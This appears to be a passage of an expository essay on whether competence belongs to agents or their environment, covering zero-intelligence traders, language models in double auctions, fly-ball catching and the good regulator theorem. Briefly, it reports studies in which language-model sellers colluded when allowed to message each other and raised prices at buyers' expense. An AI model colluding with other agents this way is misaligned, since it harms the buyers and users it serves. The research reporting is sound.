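Sunder describes similar calculations for the least favourable markets, in which many unsuitable buyers compete for a single unit. Allocating the unit at random can bring expected efficiency close to zero. Making bids binding and giving priority to the highest one guarantees at least 75 per cent, and letting sellers make asks as well raises this minimum to 81 per cent. Efficiency stays this high because buyers with very low values rarely win, and those with fairly high values, who win more often, waste less when they do. The random traders have no information about any of this, but their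 success depends on the auction's rules, much as the path of Simon's ant depends on the shape of the beach.

### The bar on losses

Gode and Sunder regarded the ban on loss-making trades as part of the market because traders must be able to settle their accounts. Tubaro disagrees. An exchange can stop a buyer from spending more money than she has. But if she has $500 and values the good at $10, only she knows that $10 is her limit. In the experiment, the software knew everyone's values and could block bad offers, which no real exchange could do. Tubaro concludes that the traders have more than zero intelligence, because they can recognise a trade that would leave them worse off.

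This objection seems right, and it changes how one should divide the credit. In the six-trader market, the traders' refusal to accept a loss raises the average gain from 6 to at least 8.2, and price priority then adds the rest.

It also helped that traders with several units had to trade them in order, with buyers starting with the unit they valued most and sellers with the cheapest. Tubaro sees some rationality in this too, since it amounts to meeting the most urgent need first. Gode and Sunder got the same results when each trader had only one unit, so the ordering cannot fully explain them.

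The departure of successful traders matters more for prices. Once buyer 10 has bought from seller 2, the only possible trade is between buyer 8 and seller 5, at a price between 5 and 8, which is this market's equilibrium range. Prices converge without anyone learning, because the remaining traders can trade only within a narrower range. Brewer and co-workers tested this in 2002 by giving traders new units as they traded, so that supply and demand never shrank. Random traders then showed no tendency towards equilibrium, while human traders did better. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* reports a replication showing that the 1993 results also depend on a previously unnoticed detail of the trading procedure.

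### Markets where random traders miss the price

Cliff and Bruten (1997) showed in *Zero is Not Enough* that the average price among random traders matches the equilibrium price only for some shapes of supply and demand. The lecture *Market-Based Systems* (Cliff, 2008) explains why. A trade needs a bid and an ask that cross, so the likely prices are those where the two ranges of random quotes overlap. When supply and demand are mirror images, the overlap is symmetrical around the equilibrium price, so the average matches it. Otherwise, the average differs from the equilibrium price by an amount that one can calculate in advance.

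For example, suppose that every seller has a cost of 50, every buyer has a value of 100, and there are more sellers than buyers. Competition among sellers should push the price down to 50, but a random seller never asks less than 50 and nearly always asks more. If one buyer and one seller quote at a time, the average price is about 67 when they trade at the ask and about 83 when they trade at the bid. The traders still realise all the possible gains, even though the price is far too high, because every buyer ends up with a unit and all sellers have the same cost.

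Cliff and Bruten proposed a slightly more capable trader called "zero-intelligence-plus", or ZIP, which adjusts its profit margin in response to the market. A seller with a cost of 50 and a margin of 20 per cent asks 60. It raises its margin if it sees a trade at a higher price, and lowers it if it is losing sales to cheaper rivals. Each adjustment closes a fixed fraction of the gap between its current price and a target, so with a fraction of 0.3 and a target of 70, the ask moves from 60 to 63. This small amount of adaptation brought prices significantly closer to those of human traders.

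Random traders are still a useful model of some markets. *The predictive power of zero intelligence in financial markets* (Farmer, Patelli and Zovko, 2005) tests a model with randomly placed orders against data from the London Stock Exchange. Cliff himself cites Farmer's work as a sign that such models can be very informative.

### Language models in the double auction

A random program can realise 99 per cent of the gains. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, repeated Smith's experiment with far more capable programs, the large language models behind chatbots. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers, all run by the same model, traded for five rounds. The equilibrium was six trades per round at a price of $2.00.

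None of the three models tested converged fully. Average efficiency per round ranged from 36 to 67 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 58 to 83 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smallest model, GPT-5.4 mini, did best, improving from 79 to 91 per cent over the five rounds. Its prices also moved towards equilibrium, but in the last round they were still about three times as dispersed as those of Smith's human traders.

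The main cause was haggling. The models usually improved on the standing offer by one cent, the smallest step that would put them in front. GPT-5.4 mostly waited until the gap between bid and ask had almost closed. At a cent a step, closing a one-dollar gap takes about a hundred offers, and each round allowed the 22 traders at most 300 turns between them. Random traders never have this problem because their offers vary widely. The comparison with Gode and Sunder's 99 per cent is loose, since the markets and time limits differed. Struski and colleagues also acknowledge that longer rounds might have produced more trades.

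In *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub, 2026), language models initially traded more electricity than random bidders or a simple learning algorithm, which first had to try out different prices. When language models controlled all the traders, however, the sellers gradually raised prices at the buyers' expense.

High prices of this kind might suggest collusion. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) found that language-model sellers colluded significantly more when they could message each other. Struski and colleagues warn against inferring collusion from prices alone, because their models often failed to reach the competitive price even when there was no sign of conspiracy. Turning the sellers' message channel on and off is a better test because it changes a possible cause.

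### When the rules change

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas published an objection to this sort of inference, now called the Lucas critique. Governments were using statistical models, fitted to past data, to predict the effects of new policies. Lucas pointed out that the patterns in the data depended on how people had responded to the old policies, and that people would respond differently to new ones. For example, past data might show that unemployment falls when inflation rises. But if a government tries to create jobs by raising inflation, workers and firms come to expect higher prices and build them into wages, and unemployment no longer falls as the data predicted.

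A record of how traders behave may not predict what they will do after the rules change. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays their own bid, buyers have a reason to bid less than the good is worth to them. If the auctioneer changes the rule so that the winner pays only the second-highest bid, a buyer's best policy is to bid the full value. Someone who had memorised the old bids would predict the new ones badly.

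This problem also affects "as if" models. They can calculate the best policy under the new rule, but the evidence that people behave as if they optimised comes from the old one. Friedman's argument from selection has the same limitation, because a firm that prospered through a lucky habit will keep the habit after conditions change, at least until its losses force it out of the market. The "as if" treatment doesn't distinguish between traders who recalculate, traders who learn slowly and traders who carry on as before. These traders can look identical until the change, like the two players in the coin game while the coins were fair.

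Sometimes the optimising model does worse than the random one. In laboratory experiments, a price ceiling above the equilibrium price makes a difference, although equilibrium theory predicts that it shouldn't, because nobody needs to trade at a higher price. Gode and Sunder (2003), in *Double Auction Dynamics*, found that random traders account for many, though not all, of these effects. In Sunder's classroom market, a random seller with a cost of $34 asks $117 on average when asks can go up to $200. A ceiling of $120 would lower that average to $77, even though $120 is well above the predicted price of $82 to $86. The random model captures such effects because it includes the steps by which offers become trades, which the equilibrium calculation leaves out.

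### Trader, market or both

Whether the competence belongs to the traders or to the market depends partly on the outcome in question. For the total gain, there is a good case for crediting the market. No trader aims at the total or has the information to calculate it, and the total barely changed when a line of code replaced the business students. Tubaro quotes Gode and Sunder's later view that "if the trading rules are 'smart', the traders need not be."

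Such traders might be described as "scaffolded agents", a term from the forum post *Scaffolded Reproducers, Scaffolded Agents*. The term is based on biologists' distinction between organisms that reproduce by themselves and "scaffolded" reproducers such as viruses, which need the machinery of a cell. Similarly, a scaffolded agent can achieve its goals only by relying on "agentic machinery" that is not its own. The post tentatively distinguishes this from a person using a hammer, because a person has hands and a brain that can find and use many tools for many purposes, while a virus has to wait for a particular kind of cell. A random trader is closer to the virus, since it can only submit prices and wait for the auction to match them. It may not even be an agent in this sense, as its only hint of a goal is that it avoids losses.

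The case for crediting the trader rather than the auction is stronger when the outcome is an individual trader's profit. Individual skill can be measured only in markets that mix different kinds of traders, because when all traders are identical, one trader's better price is another's worse one. Cliff describes experiments at IBM in 2001 in which people traded against programs. On a scale where 1 is the profit a trader would make at the equilibrium price, ZIP programs averaged 1.03 and people 0.88. Wright and Wellman, in *Evaluating the Stability of Non-Adaptive Trading in Continuous Double Auctions*, likewise found that a program trained by trial and error could profit by departing from the strategies of simple random traders. All traders in each market faced the same auction, so the auction cannot explain why some earned more.

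But even individual skill depends on the other traders. A very simple program called Sniper won an earlier tournament by waiting until the gap between bid and ask was small and then taking the deal. It relied on others to do the bargaining, and Cliff notes that it does poorly against copies of itself.

The market also doesn't count as part of the random traders under extended embodiment, the idea that an agent's body can grow to include things around it. On this view, an agent extends its body when it sets up systems that regulate its surroundings, or turns existing ones to its own use. The random traders neither built the auction nor direct it. A company that designs an exchange to serve its own ends might meet the condition. In a thought experiment about extended embodiment, a tribe finds a superintelligent stone that can talk but not move. The stone persuades people to act for it, and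 they become its arms, legs, eyes and ears. It later sets up institutions that carry out its wishes with little supervision.

Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, argue that the ability to perform a task belongs to the agent and its context together. They compare it to the ability of a battery, a wire and a socket to light a bulb, which no part has alone and which is lost if any part is removed. The six-trader market partly fits this description, since it reaches 98 per cent only with both the traders' refusal to make a loss and the auction's priority for good offers. Unlike the circuit, though, the market still achieves something when one of these is missing, so the contribution of each can be measured.

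Such measurements don't always yield a fixed share for each side. Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, placed the same language models, with the same values and costs, in markets with different rules. In a call market, everyone submits a price and a central procedure matches them. In bilateral bargaining, chance pairs each buyer with a seller, and each of the two makes one proposal. The percentages of possible gains for three of the models were:

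| Market | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 98.2 | 63.8 | 100.0 |
| Double auction | 89.1 | 81.4 | 35.2 |
| Bilateral bargaining | 57.1 | 33.2 | 81.0 |

Gemini did best of the three in the call market and in bargaining, and worst by far in the double auction. Neither a ranking of models nor a ranking of markets would predict that, and Chupilkin concludes that researchers should study the pairing of model and institution. Attributing competence to the pair seems best when both the traders and the rules may change. It is reasonable to credit the market alone for Gode and Sunder's result, but only for total gains in a double auction where traders avoid losses and keep making varied offers. GPT-5.4 had instructions never to trade at a loss, but it still left a third or more of the gains unrealised because it did not raise its bids by more than a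 cent.

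## A fielder catching a fly ball

Friedman's billiard player makes his shots as if he had calculated every angle, and a baseball outfielder seems to do something similar. The fielder may start many metres from where a fly ball will come down and still arrive just in time to catch it. An observer could describe this skill quite well by supposing that the fielder solves the equations of the ball's flight and runs to the predicted spot.

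The fielder has little information for such a calculation. *Do Fielders Know Where to Go to Catch the Ball* (McLeod and Dienes, 1996) compares three balls launched at about 22, 24 and 26 metres per second towards a fielder 45 metres away. They land 5 metres in front of the fielder, at the fielder's position and 5 metres behind. Their paths hardly differ in the first 0.84 seconds, yet by then most competent fielders have started running the right way. Air resistance complicates the calculation further, since it can shorten the flight of a well-hit baseball by up to 40 per cent, according to one estimate that McLeod and Dienes cite.

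### The view from the landing point

In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman showed that a fielder could get useful guidance just from watching how the ball climbs in their view. His analysis ignores air resistance. The ball's angle of elevation, α, is the angle between the horizontal and the line from the fielder's eye to the ball. Its tangent is the ball's height above eye level divided by its horizontal distance from the fielder.

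Suppose the ball starts at eye level with horizontal speed v and vertical speed w. After t seconds its height is wt − gt²/2, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. It comes back to eye level at time T = 2w/g, and substituting w = gT/2 turns the height into gt(T − t)/2. A fielder at the landing point is a distance vT from the bat, and the ball has covered vt of this, so v(T − t) remains. Dividing the height by the remaining distance gives

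tan α = [gt(T − t)/2] / [v(T − t)] = (g/2v) × t

The factor T − t cancels, so the tangent grows at the constant rate g/(2v) for the whole flight.

For example, let both speeds be 20 metres per second and round g to 10 metres per second squared. The ball is in the air for 4 seconds and lands 80 metres away, and the tangent grows by 10/40 = 0.25 every second. Fielders who stand still in the wrong place see something different:

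| Time | Ball's height | Tangent seen from landing point | From 10 m too deep | From 10 m too close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 15 m | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 2 s | 20 m | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 3 s | 15 m | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 3.5 s | 8.75 m | 0.88 | 0.44 | Ball directly overhead |

For the fielder who is 10 metres too deep, the tangent grows by 0.21 in the first second, 0.19 in the next and 0.10 in the third, then shrinks as the ball drops in front. For the fielder who is 10 metres too close, it grows faster and faster until the ball passes overhead. The change in the tangent's rate of growth is the ball's optical acceleration, which is zero if the ball is coming to the fielder, negative if the ball will fall short and positive if it will go overhead.

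### Running to keep the rate constant

This suggests a rule for catching. The fielder should run so that the tangent keeps growing at a constant rate, moving forward if its growth is slowing down and back if it is speeding up.

Chapman considered a fielder who runs at a constant speed. In the example, a fielder who starts 10 metres too deep can run in at 2.5 metres per second and meet the ball after 4 seconds. The gap between fielder and ball closes at 22.5 metres per second, so the tangent grows steadily by 10/45, or about 0.22, per second. McLeod and Dienes object that a fielder could choose this speed only by knowing where and when the ball will land, which is the problem the rule was supposed to solve.

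They also show that the speed doesn't have to be constant. The ball's height is its horizontal distance from the fielder multiplied by the tangent. If the tangent is still positive and finite when the ball comes down to eye level, where its height is zero, the distance must be zero too. A fielder who keeps the tangent growing at any constant rate will therefore meet the ball.

Suppose the fielder who is 10 metres too deep stands still for one second, then runs so that the tangent keeps growing at the rate it has reached by then, about 0.20 per second. The fielder has to run 2.2 metres in the next second, 3.7 in the one after and 4.1 in the last, speeding up throughout, and reaches the landing point when the ball does, without having known where it would be.

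The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer describes a simpler rule, often called the gaze heuristic, in which the fielder keeps the angle of gaze constant. McLeod and Dienes point out that this can send the fielder the wrong way while the ball is still rising. If the fielder in the example fixed the angle after one second, they would have to be 43 metres further back a second later, and then run all the way in again. Letting the angle grow avoids this detour.

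### What the rule takes for granted

The fielder can follow Chapman's rule without knowing the strength of gravity or the speed of the ball, but the rule works only because gravity brings the ball down, the ball keeps moving towards the fielder, and its early flight is a fair guide to the rest. Under these conditions, the optical acceleration sends the fielder in the right direction. McLeod and Dienes report that the sign of this acceleration is almost always correct for a fielder who is standing still, whatever the air resistance.

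Other conditions concern the body. The fielder must be able to run fast enough and must catch the ball near eye level, stretching the arms to correct small errors. Human vision is not very sensitive to acceleration, but according to work that McLeod and Dienes cite, it is good enough to produce the running they observed. All these conditions are tacit structure in the fielder's situation.

Some balls violate these conditions. *Paradoxical pop-ups* (McBeath, Nathan and colleagues, 2008) describes towering hits whose paths have loops or sharp points near the top. Even professional players sometimes waver back and forth as they approach these balls, because the strange flight makes the optical rule misleading. Wang, McBeath and Sugar (2015) cite this work as evidence that fielders keep cancelling optical acceleration even in these extreme cases. If so, the wavering is the kind of mistake that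 Simon thought would reveal an agent's internal structure.

### Three accounts of the same catch

Psychologists have mainly debated three accounts of how fielders know where to run. On the prediction account, which *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is* traces to Saxberg, the fielder perceives the ball's initial speed, direction and angle, uses them to simulate its flight internally, and runs to the predicted landing point. This requires a world model, meaning information in the fielder from which the consequences of actions can be predicted.

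In the account based on Chapman's rule, the fielder cancels optical acceleration by running forward or back. A separate rule covers balls that land to one side. In one version, the fielder runs so that the compass direction to the ball stays constant.

McBeath, Shaffer and Kaiser proposed a third account in 1995, the linear optical trajectory, in which the fielder runs so that the ball's image appears to travel along a straight line. This means keeping the ratio of tan α to tan β constant, where β is the horizontal angle the fielder sees between the ball and the place where it was hit. One rule then controls both forward and sideways running.

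All three accounts predict successful catches and similar running paths, as Brown University (2010) notes in reporting on its researchers' work. A complete record of a fielder's catches and misses would therefore not show which account is right.

The way fielders run is more informative. McLeod and Dienes filmed six skilled catchers, each facing about 50 balls from a bowling machine. The catchers were almost always still moving when they caught the ball, unless they had only a metre or two to cover. In a further test, one fielder ran 8 to 10 metres to catch balls that were in the air for about 4 seconds on a high path or about 3 on a lower one. He ran more slowly for the higher balls, although someone who knew the landing point would have had good reason to get there early and wait.

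The runs had little in common except that the optical acceleration stayed close to zero. McLeod and Dienes found a statistically reliable departure from zero in only three of 42 sampled catches. One missed catch also fits the rule. A fielder who started back too slowly for a high ball kept accelerating until it went over his head, whereas on a successful run to about the same place he stopped accelerating once the optical acceleration reached zero.

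These results count against the idea that fielders predict where the ball will land and hurry there. But McLeod and Dienes acknowledge that fielders might know the landing point and not use the information.

### Changing the ball's flight

In ordinary play, a ball's early flight is closely related to its later flight, so a fielder who relies on a forecast and one who responds to the ball's current motion will tend to run in similar ways. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to break this relationship.

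Fink, Foo and Warren (2009), in *Catching fly balls in virtual reality*, did so by changing the ball's vertical motion in mid-flight. Eight baseball players and four softball players from university teams each wore a headset that showed a virtual ball, and ran freely in a space about 12 metres square. Some balls followed physically impossible paths. The researchers recorded the positions of each player's head and glove, which showed how the player was trying to make the catch.

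The three accounts predict different responses to such a change. A fielder running to a point predicted from the early flight should keep heading there. A fielder cancelling optical acceleration should mainly adjust their running forward or back. A fielder keeping the ball's image on a straight line should also adjust their sideways running, because that rule ties the horizontal angle to the vertical one.

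The players tracked the ball continuously and ran forward or back to cancel its optical acceleration. Fink and colleagues concluded that the results supported Chapman's rule and conflicted with the other two accounts. Warren, the senior researcher, argued that fielders don't need heavy computation to predict the landing point, contrary to theories that people use a mental model of physics to control their movements.

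The experiment is strong evidence that fielders don't rely on a single prediction made at the start of the flight. It is weaker evidence against the idea that they keep revising a prediction, because a fielder who did that would also respond to a change in mid-flight.

### Changing gravity

*The predictive outfielder* (Aguado and López-Moliner, 2025) proposes a model of this kind. It requires the fielder to know the strength of gravity and the ball's true size. At the start of the flight, the ball's apparent size gives its distance. Multiplying this distance by the speed at which the angle of elevation rises gives the ball's upward speed. Doubling the upward speed and dividing by g gives the flight time. The fielder can then estimate how far the ball will travel, and repeats the estimate while running.

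Under normal gravity, this model and the cancelling rule predict almost the same paths. To distinguish them, Aguado and López-Moliner made gravity in a virtual environment 10 per cent weaker or stronger than on Earth. They tested 12 people and analysed data from 11. The ball started 40 metres away and always landed 3 metres from where the participant had stood, in one of ten directions. It disappeared after nine-tenths of its flight, and participants received no feedback on their success.

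A fielder who relies on the wrong value of gravity will misjudge the flight. If gravity is 10 per cent stronger than on Earth, a ball that stays up for 3.5 seconds must start with 10 per cent more upward speed than it would need on Earth. A fielder who assumed Earth's gravity would therefore expect a flight of 3.85 seconds and would tend to go too far back.

When gravity was stronger, the participants' paths at first bent further away from the ball, as the predictive model implies. For balls that landed in front, the paths simulated with the cancelling rule shifted in the opposite direction, and adding adjustable parameters to the rule did not remove the mismatch. The predictive model fitted best with a mixture of 81 per cent simulated gravity and 19 per cent Earth's gravity. For a 3.5-second flight under the stronger gravity, this mixture gives an error of only about 0.06 seconds, so participants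 seem to have picked up most of the change in gravity from what they saw.

These results reopen the question that Fink and colleagues seemed to have settled, but they don't contradict the earlier data, because Fink and colleagues had not varied gravity. The predictive model also has faults, since it did not capture how gravity affected the participants' sideways speed and it ignores air resistance. Aguado and López-Moliner allow that people might get the information about gravity from a combination of visual cues, so the brain may not need to store a value for g.

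### When the ball is out of sight

People can make some predictions about a ball's flight. Bosco, Delle Monache and Lacquaniti (2012), in *Catching What We Can't See*, had 24 people use a computer mouse to move an outfielder on a screen and press a button at the moment of the catch. The ball was always visible in one session, but in another it vanished for the last 0.75 to 1.25 seconds of its flight. On some trials, the ball became weightless or twice as heavy half a second before the point where it would vanish.

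When the ball stayed visible, average timing errors were at most about 0.05 seconds. When it vanished, participants pressed the button almost 0.4 seconds too early for weightless balls and about 0.06 seconds too late for heavy ones. These errors are what one would expect if participants assumed normal gravity, since a weightless ball takes longer to come down and a heavy one takes less.

Experience also affected the predictions. Participants who had seen the altered flights about a month earlier timed the hidden heavy balls almost correctly but pressed too early for hidden balls under normal gravity. Participants without this experience timed the normal-gravity balls well.

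These experiments don't show that real fielders run by prediction. The ball moved across the screen from left to right, so participants never saw it as an outfielder does and could not have used Chapman's rule. Their predictions were also poor. In the experiment that scored each attempt as a hit or a miss, they caught between 11 and 41 per cent of visible balls, depending on the group and the strength of gravity, but fewer than 3 per cent of hidden ones. People seem to fall back on prediction when they can't see the ball.

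Fielders can also judge whether a ball is within reach. Chapman's rule alone does not allow this, because a fielder following it knows when to speed up but not whether they can run fast enough. Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*, tried to extend the rule by adding a fielder's maximum speed and acceleration, and concluded that people's judgments do not rest on cancelling optical acceleration. Even a fielder who runs by the rule must therefore use other information to judge whether a ball is within reach.

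### Following a rule without containing it

A fielder's running can satisfy a rule even if nothing in the fielder's head computes that rule. Belousov, Neumann and colleagues (2016) demonstrated this with a simulated catcher in *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies*. The catcher estimates the ball's position and speed, and tracks its own uncertainty, which grows when it looks away. It plans its movements up to the catch to limit the expected miss, the uncertainty and the energy used. It carries out the first step of the plan, takes in new information and plans again. To make its running realistic, the researchers based its speed limits on Usain Bolt's sprints and on records for running backwards.

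The simulated catcher first attempted a catch from an earlier experiment with people, in which the ball flew 15 metres in 3 seconds and the catcher started about 6 metres from the landing point. It kept the optical acceleration near zero and the ball's image on an almost straight line, and it satisfied two rules for sideways running, all with about the same precision as the people. But *Computational elements of natural vision* (Rothkopf and Hayhoe, 2025) emphasises that the simulated catcher neither measures nor represents any of the angles in these rules.

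The rules failed when the ball was too far away to reach by running backwards or sideways. The simulated catcher then turned away from the ball, sprinted, and looked back later. It relied more on prediction when its reactions were slow and the ball's flight was predictable, running straight for the expected landing point. It looked back more often when the flight was less predictable.

*Solvable models of learning to pursue a moving target* (2026) derives a similar range of behaviour mathematically. If the agent is not penalised for its distance from the target along the way, and gets no reward for catching it sooner, the best policy is to head straight for the predicted meeting point. Penalising distance shifts the best policy towards chasing the target's current position.

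Friedman described people as optimisers even though they might be following habits. Belousov and colleagues show that an optimiser can also behave as if it were following a simple habit. Their simulation involved no human participants, so it shows that optimisation could produce the observed running but not that it does so in people. Even if fielders do cancel optical acceleration, they may not calculate tangents. McLeod and Dienes suggest that they could get the same result by letting their angle of gaze rise more and more slowly.

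Researchers have made progress on how fielders catch fly balls without examining their brains. Changing the ball's flight showed that fielders don't rely on a single early prediction of where it will land, which counting catches could not have shown. Changing gravity distinguished two accounts that are almost impossible to tell apart on Earth. These experiments support conclusions about the fielder's internal rule, though several internal processes may still produce the same running under every condition tested so far.

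Rothkopf and Hayhoe propose another intervention, sending balls over the fielder's head from behind. The simulated catcher alternates between looking where it is running and looking at the ball, whereas the optical rules imply different behaviour. In the 1954 World Series, Willie Mays turned his back on the ball, ran to the centre-field fence and caught it over his shoulder. This looks like prediction, but Brown University's report suggests he may also have been lucky.

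## Doorstops, thermostats and bacteria that keep a quantity steady

A fielder who catches balls by predicting their flight needs a world model. Many simpler things also seem to need one, because they keep some quantity steady despite disturbances. For example, a thermostat holds a room near a set temperature when the weather changes, and a cow's body does the same for its blood. Anything that does this is a regulator. Does a regulator's success prove that it contains a model?

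Conant and Ashby (1970) argued in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* that a good regulator must model the system it regulates. They worked in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals, where people often built a model of a system before designing something to control it. Conant and Ashby wrote that this step had been considered optional, but that their theorem showed it was necessary. They also concluded that the brain, if it is to regulate successfully and efficiently for its owner's survival, must learn by forming models of its environment.

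### What the 1970 theorem proves

In Conant and Ashby's setup, the state of a system, S, and the action of a regulator, R, together determine an outcome, Z. One of their examples is a hunter shooting at a pheasant. The bird's angle, the wind and the light vary, and the hunter's brain has to respond so that the shot still hits.

One might expect a good regulator to be one that brings about good outcomes. Conant and Ashby consider this definition, but for the theorem they measure success by the entropy of the outcome,

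H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

which is low when the outcome is nearly always the same. It is zero for a certain outcome, 0.72 bits for two outcomes with probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent, and 1 bit for two equally likely ones. A regulator is optimal if no other regulator could make this number smaller. The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator always responds to the same state with the same action, so that R = h(S) for some function h.

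To prove this, suppose the regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another in the same state, with different outcomes. Shifting probability towards whichever outcome is already more common overall would make the distribution of outcomes more uneven and lower its entropy, so the regulator was not optimal. An optimal regulator can therefore randomise only between actions that have the same outcome. Removing this unnecessary randomness leaves one action for each state.

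Conant and Ashby call the regulator a model because a function h maps the system's states to the regulator's actions. But a function can give the same output for every input. Suppose a room takes on the outside temperature when its window is open and stays mild when the window is shut. Keeping the window shut in all weathers makes the outcome certain, so a window nailed shut is an optimal regulator. By their definition it is also a model of the weather, because h can map every state to "shut". The nailed window would still be optimal if the closed room were unbearably stuffy, because entropy measures only how much the outcome varies, not whether anyone wants it.

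In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth, who researches the theory of agents, says the paper has "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper." Wentworth thinks the proof shows at most that the simplest optimal regulators are equivalent to ones that first work out the system's state and then act on it. Equivalent regulators give the same outputs for the same inputs, so a regulator may be equivalent to one that works out the state without doing so itself. Another forum post, *Thoughts on the good regulator theorem*, describes the result as correct but trivial. Conant and Ashby acknowledged that some optimal regulators are not models even in their sense, but dismissed these as unnecessarily complex.

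### Regulators with limited information

In the proof, the regulator also knows the system's state perfectly. Wentworth removed this assumption by letting the regulator observe only some data, from which it can at best infer the probability of each state (the posterior distribution). He also replaced the goal of low entropy with high expected utility, meaning outcomes that are good on average. The simplest optimal regulator then takes the same action for any two observations that lead to the same posterior.

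Wentworth wasn't sure whether this held for entropy too. A regulator can maximise expected utility by treating each observation separately, but entropy depends on how the cases combine. If one observation always leads to outcome A and another always leads to outcome B, the outcome is certain given either observation but uncertain overall. Harwood (2025), in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, proved that the result does hold for entropy, even when chance also affects the outcome. Harwood also stresses that all these theorems are behavioural, because they restrict which inputs go with which outputs but not how the regulator gets from one to the other. The good regulator may still do the same thing whatever it observes.

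Wentworth's main result goes further, because it concerns what a regulator has to store. Here the regulator receives data in two rounds. After the first, it keeps only a summary, M, and after the second, it has to act using only M and the new data.

Suppose an adviser studies the weather charts in the morning, keeps a note and throws the charts away. If a single client will ask in the afternoon whether the chance of rain is above 50 per cent, a "yes" or "no" is enough. But suppose any of a hundred clients may turn up, each with a different threshold for cancelling an outing. If the charts imply a 30 per cent chance of rain one morning and a 40 per cent chance another, a client with a threshold of 35 per cent needs different advice on the two mornings, so the notes must differ. With enough different thresholds, the note has to contain the probability itself, and if paper is expensive, it will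 contain only that.

Wentworth gives general conditions under which the regulator's stored summary is an encoding of the posterior. The regulator must decide optimally, receive information in stages, and have a reason to store as little of it as possible. The later information must also be able to vary the problem enough that any two posteriors sometimes require different actions. A theorem on general agents similarly relies on a variety of tasks.

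From the adviser's perfect record with many clients and the fact that the charts are gone, an observer could infer, without reading the note, that it contains at least the probability of rain. The claim that it contains nothing more depends on the cost of paper, and a record of good advice is no evidence about that. An adviser with a large notebook might have copied out all the charts.

A commenter on Harwood's post complained that the theorem doesn't apply to a room thermostat, which regulates without modelling or learning anything. Harwood agreed that the theorem is a toy model and of little use for practical control problems. One difference is that a thermostat responds to the outcome, whereas the regulator in the theorem acts before the outcome occurs.

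Conant and Ashby also discussed this kind of regulation, which corrects errors after they occur, but considered it primitive. A cow's brain makes the body produce more heat when its blood cools, so the blood must cool first. Ordinarily, nerves in the skin detect cold air and trigger a response before the blood cools. When experimenters drive icy air past a cow, its blood temperature can even rise without first falling. Conant and Ashby point out that correcting errors after they occur can never remove all variation. But it can remove a lasting error completely, and studying how it does so reveals more about a regulator's internal structure than their theorem does.

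### A controller that accumulates its errors

Let y be how many degrees warmer a room is than its target, so the ideal value is 0. Let d be the effect of the weather and u the effect of a heating and cooling system, with y = u + d. The controller receives only y and has to choose u.

A simple approach is proportional control, in which the response is a fixed multiple of the error, u = −Ky. Substituting this gives y = −Ky + d, and therefore

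y = d / (1 + K)

If d = 10 and K = 4, the room stays 2 degrees too warm. The controller cools by 8 degrees only because this error remains. Raising K to 99 strengthens the response and reduces the error to 0.1 degrees, but no value of K removes it.

Another controller changes its action at each step by −0.5 times the current error and keeps the total. Starting from u = 0, it deals with the same weather as follows:

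| Step | Controller's action | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | −5 | 5 |
| 2 | −7.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | −8.75 | 1.25 |
| 10 | −9.99 | 0.01 |

The error halves at every step, and the action settles at −10. If the weather effect were 4, the action would settle at −4. Engineers call this integral control, because in continuous time the sum of past errors is an integral.

Such success does constrain what is inside the controller. Once the error is gone, the controller receives y = 0 in either weather, but it has to keep producing −10 in one and −4 in the other. A controller without memory cannot do both, because it always gives the same output for the same input. Anyone who sees the room return exactly to its target under constant disturbances of different sizes can therefore conclude that something in the controller varies with the size of the disturbance.

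This inference depends on the controller receiving nothing but y. A controller with a sensor outside the room could measure d and respond with −d, without any memory, much as the cow's skin warns of cold air. From inside the room, both controllers would seem to bring the error to zero. An observer could tell them apart by altering them slightly. Changing the response of the controller with the outdoor sensor to −0.95d leaves an error of 0.5 degrees for as long as the weather stays the same. If the accumulating controller's setting changes from 0.5 to 0.4, the error still reaches zero, but more slowly.

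The memory also must not leak. If the accumulating controller loses a tenth of its stored total at each step, it settles where new corrections just replace what is lost, with an error of d/6, or about 1.7 degrees when d = 10. It would then look much like a proportional controller with K = 5.

### The internal model principle

An accumulating controller cannot fully cancel some disturbances. If d grows by 1 degree at every step, the controller's corrections lag behind, and the error settles at 1/0.5 = 2 degrees. To remove this error, the controller would also have to accumulate the rate at which its action needs to change. To cancel a disturbance that rises and falls like a wave, it would need a part that can oscillate at the same frequency.

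Control theorists have generalised this pattern into the internal model principle. Under suitable assumptions, a controller that can cancel a whole class of disturbances contains a model of whatever generates them. If the disturbance is constant, its generator is something constant, and the model is a stored value that stays constant once the error is zero.

Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, precisely define the model involved. Each environment state corresponds to one controller state, and every controller state corresponds to one or more environment states. If an environment state and a controller state correspond at one step, the states that follow them must also correspond. In the temperature example, a weather effect of 10 corresponds to a stored −10, and neither changes from one step to the next.

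Baltieri and colleagues also list the principle's assumptions. The controller can observe the whole state of the thing it controls, which a thermostat in a large building cannot do. From any starting point, the whole system must eventually reach its target states and stay in them. The environment must run on its own, unaffected by the controller. They also list further technical assumptions, one of which they find difficult to motivate. The principle is therefore much narrower than Conant and Ashby's title, but its result is more informative than their function h. A nailed window doesn't satisfy the principle unless it can hold the room at its target against every disturbance in the class.

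### How a bacterium returns to its baseline

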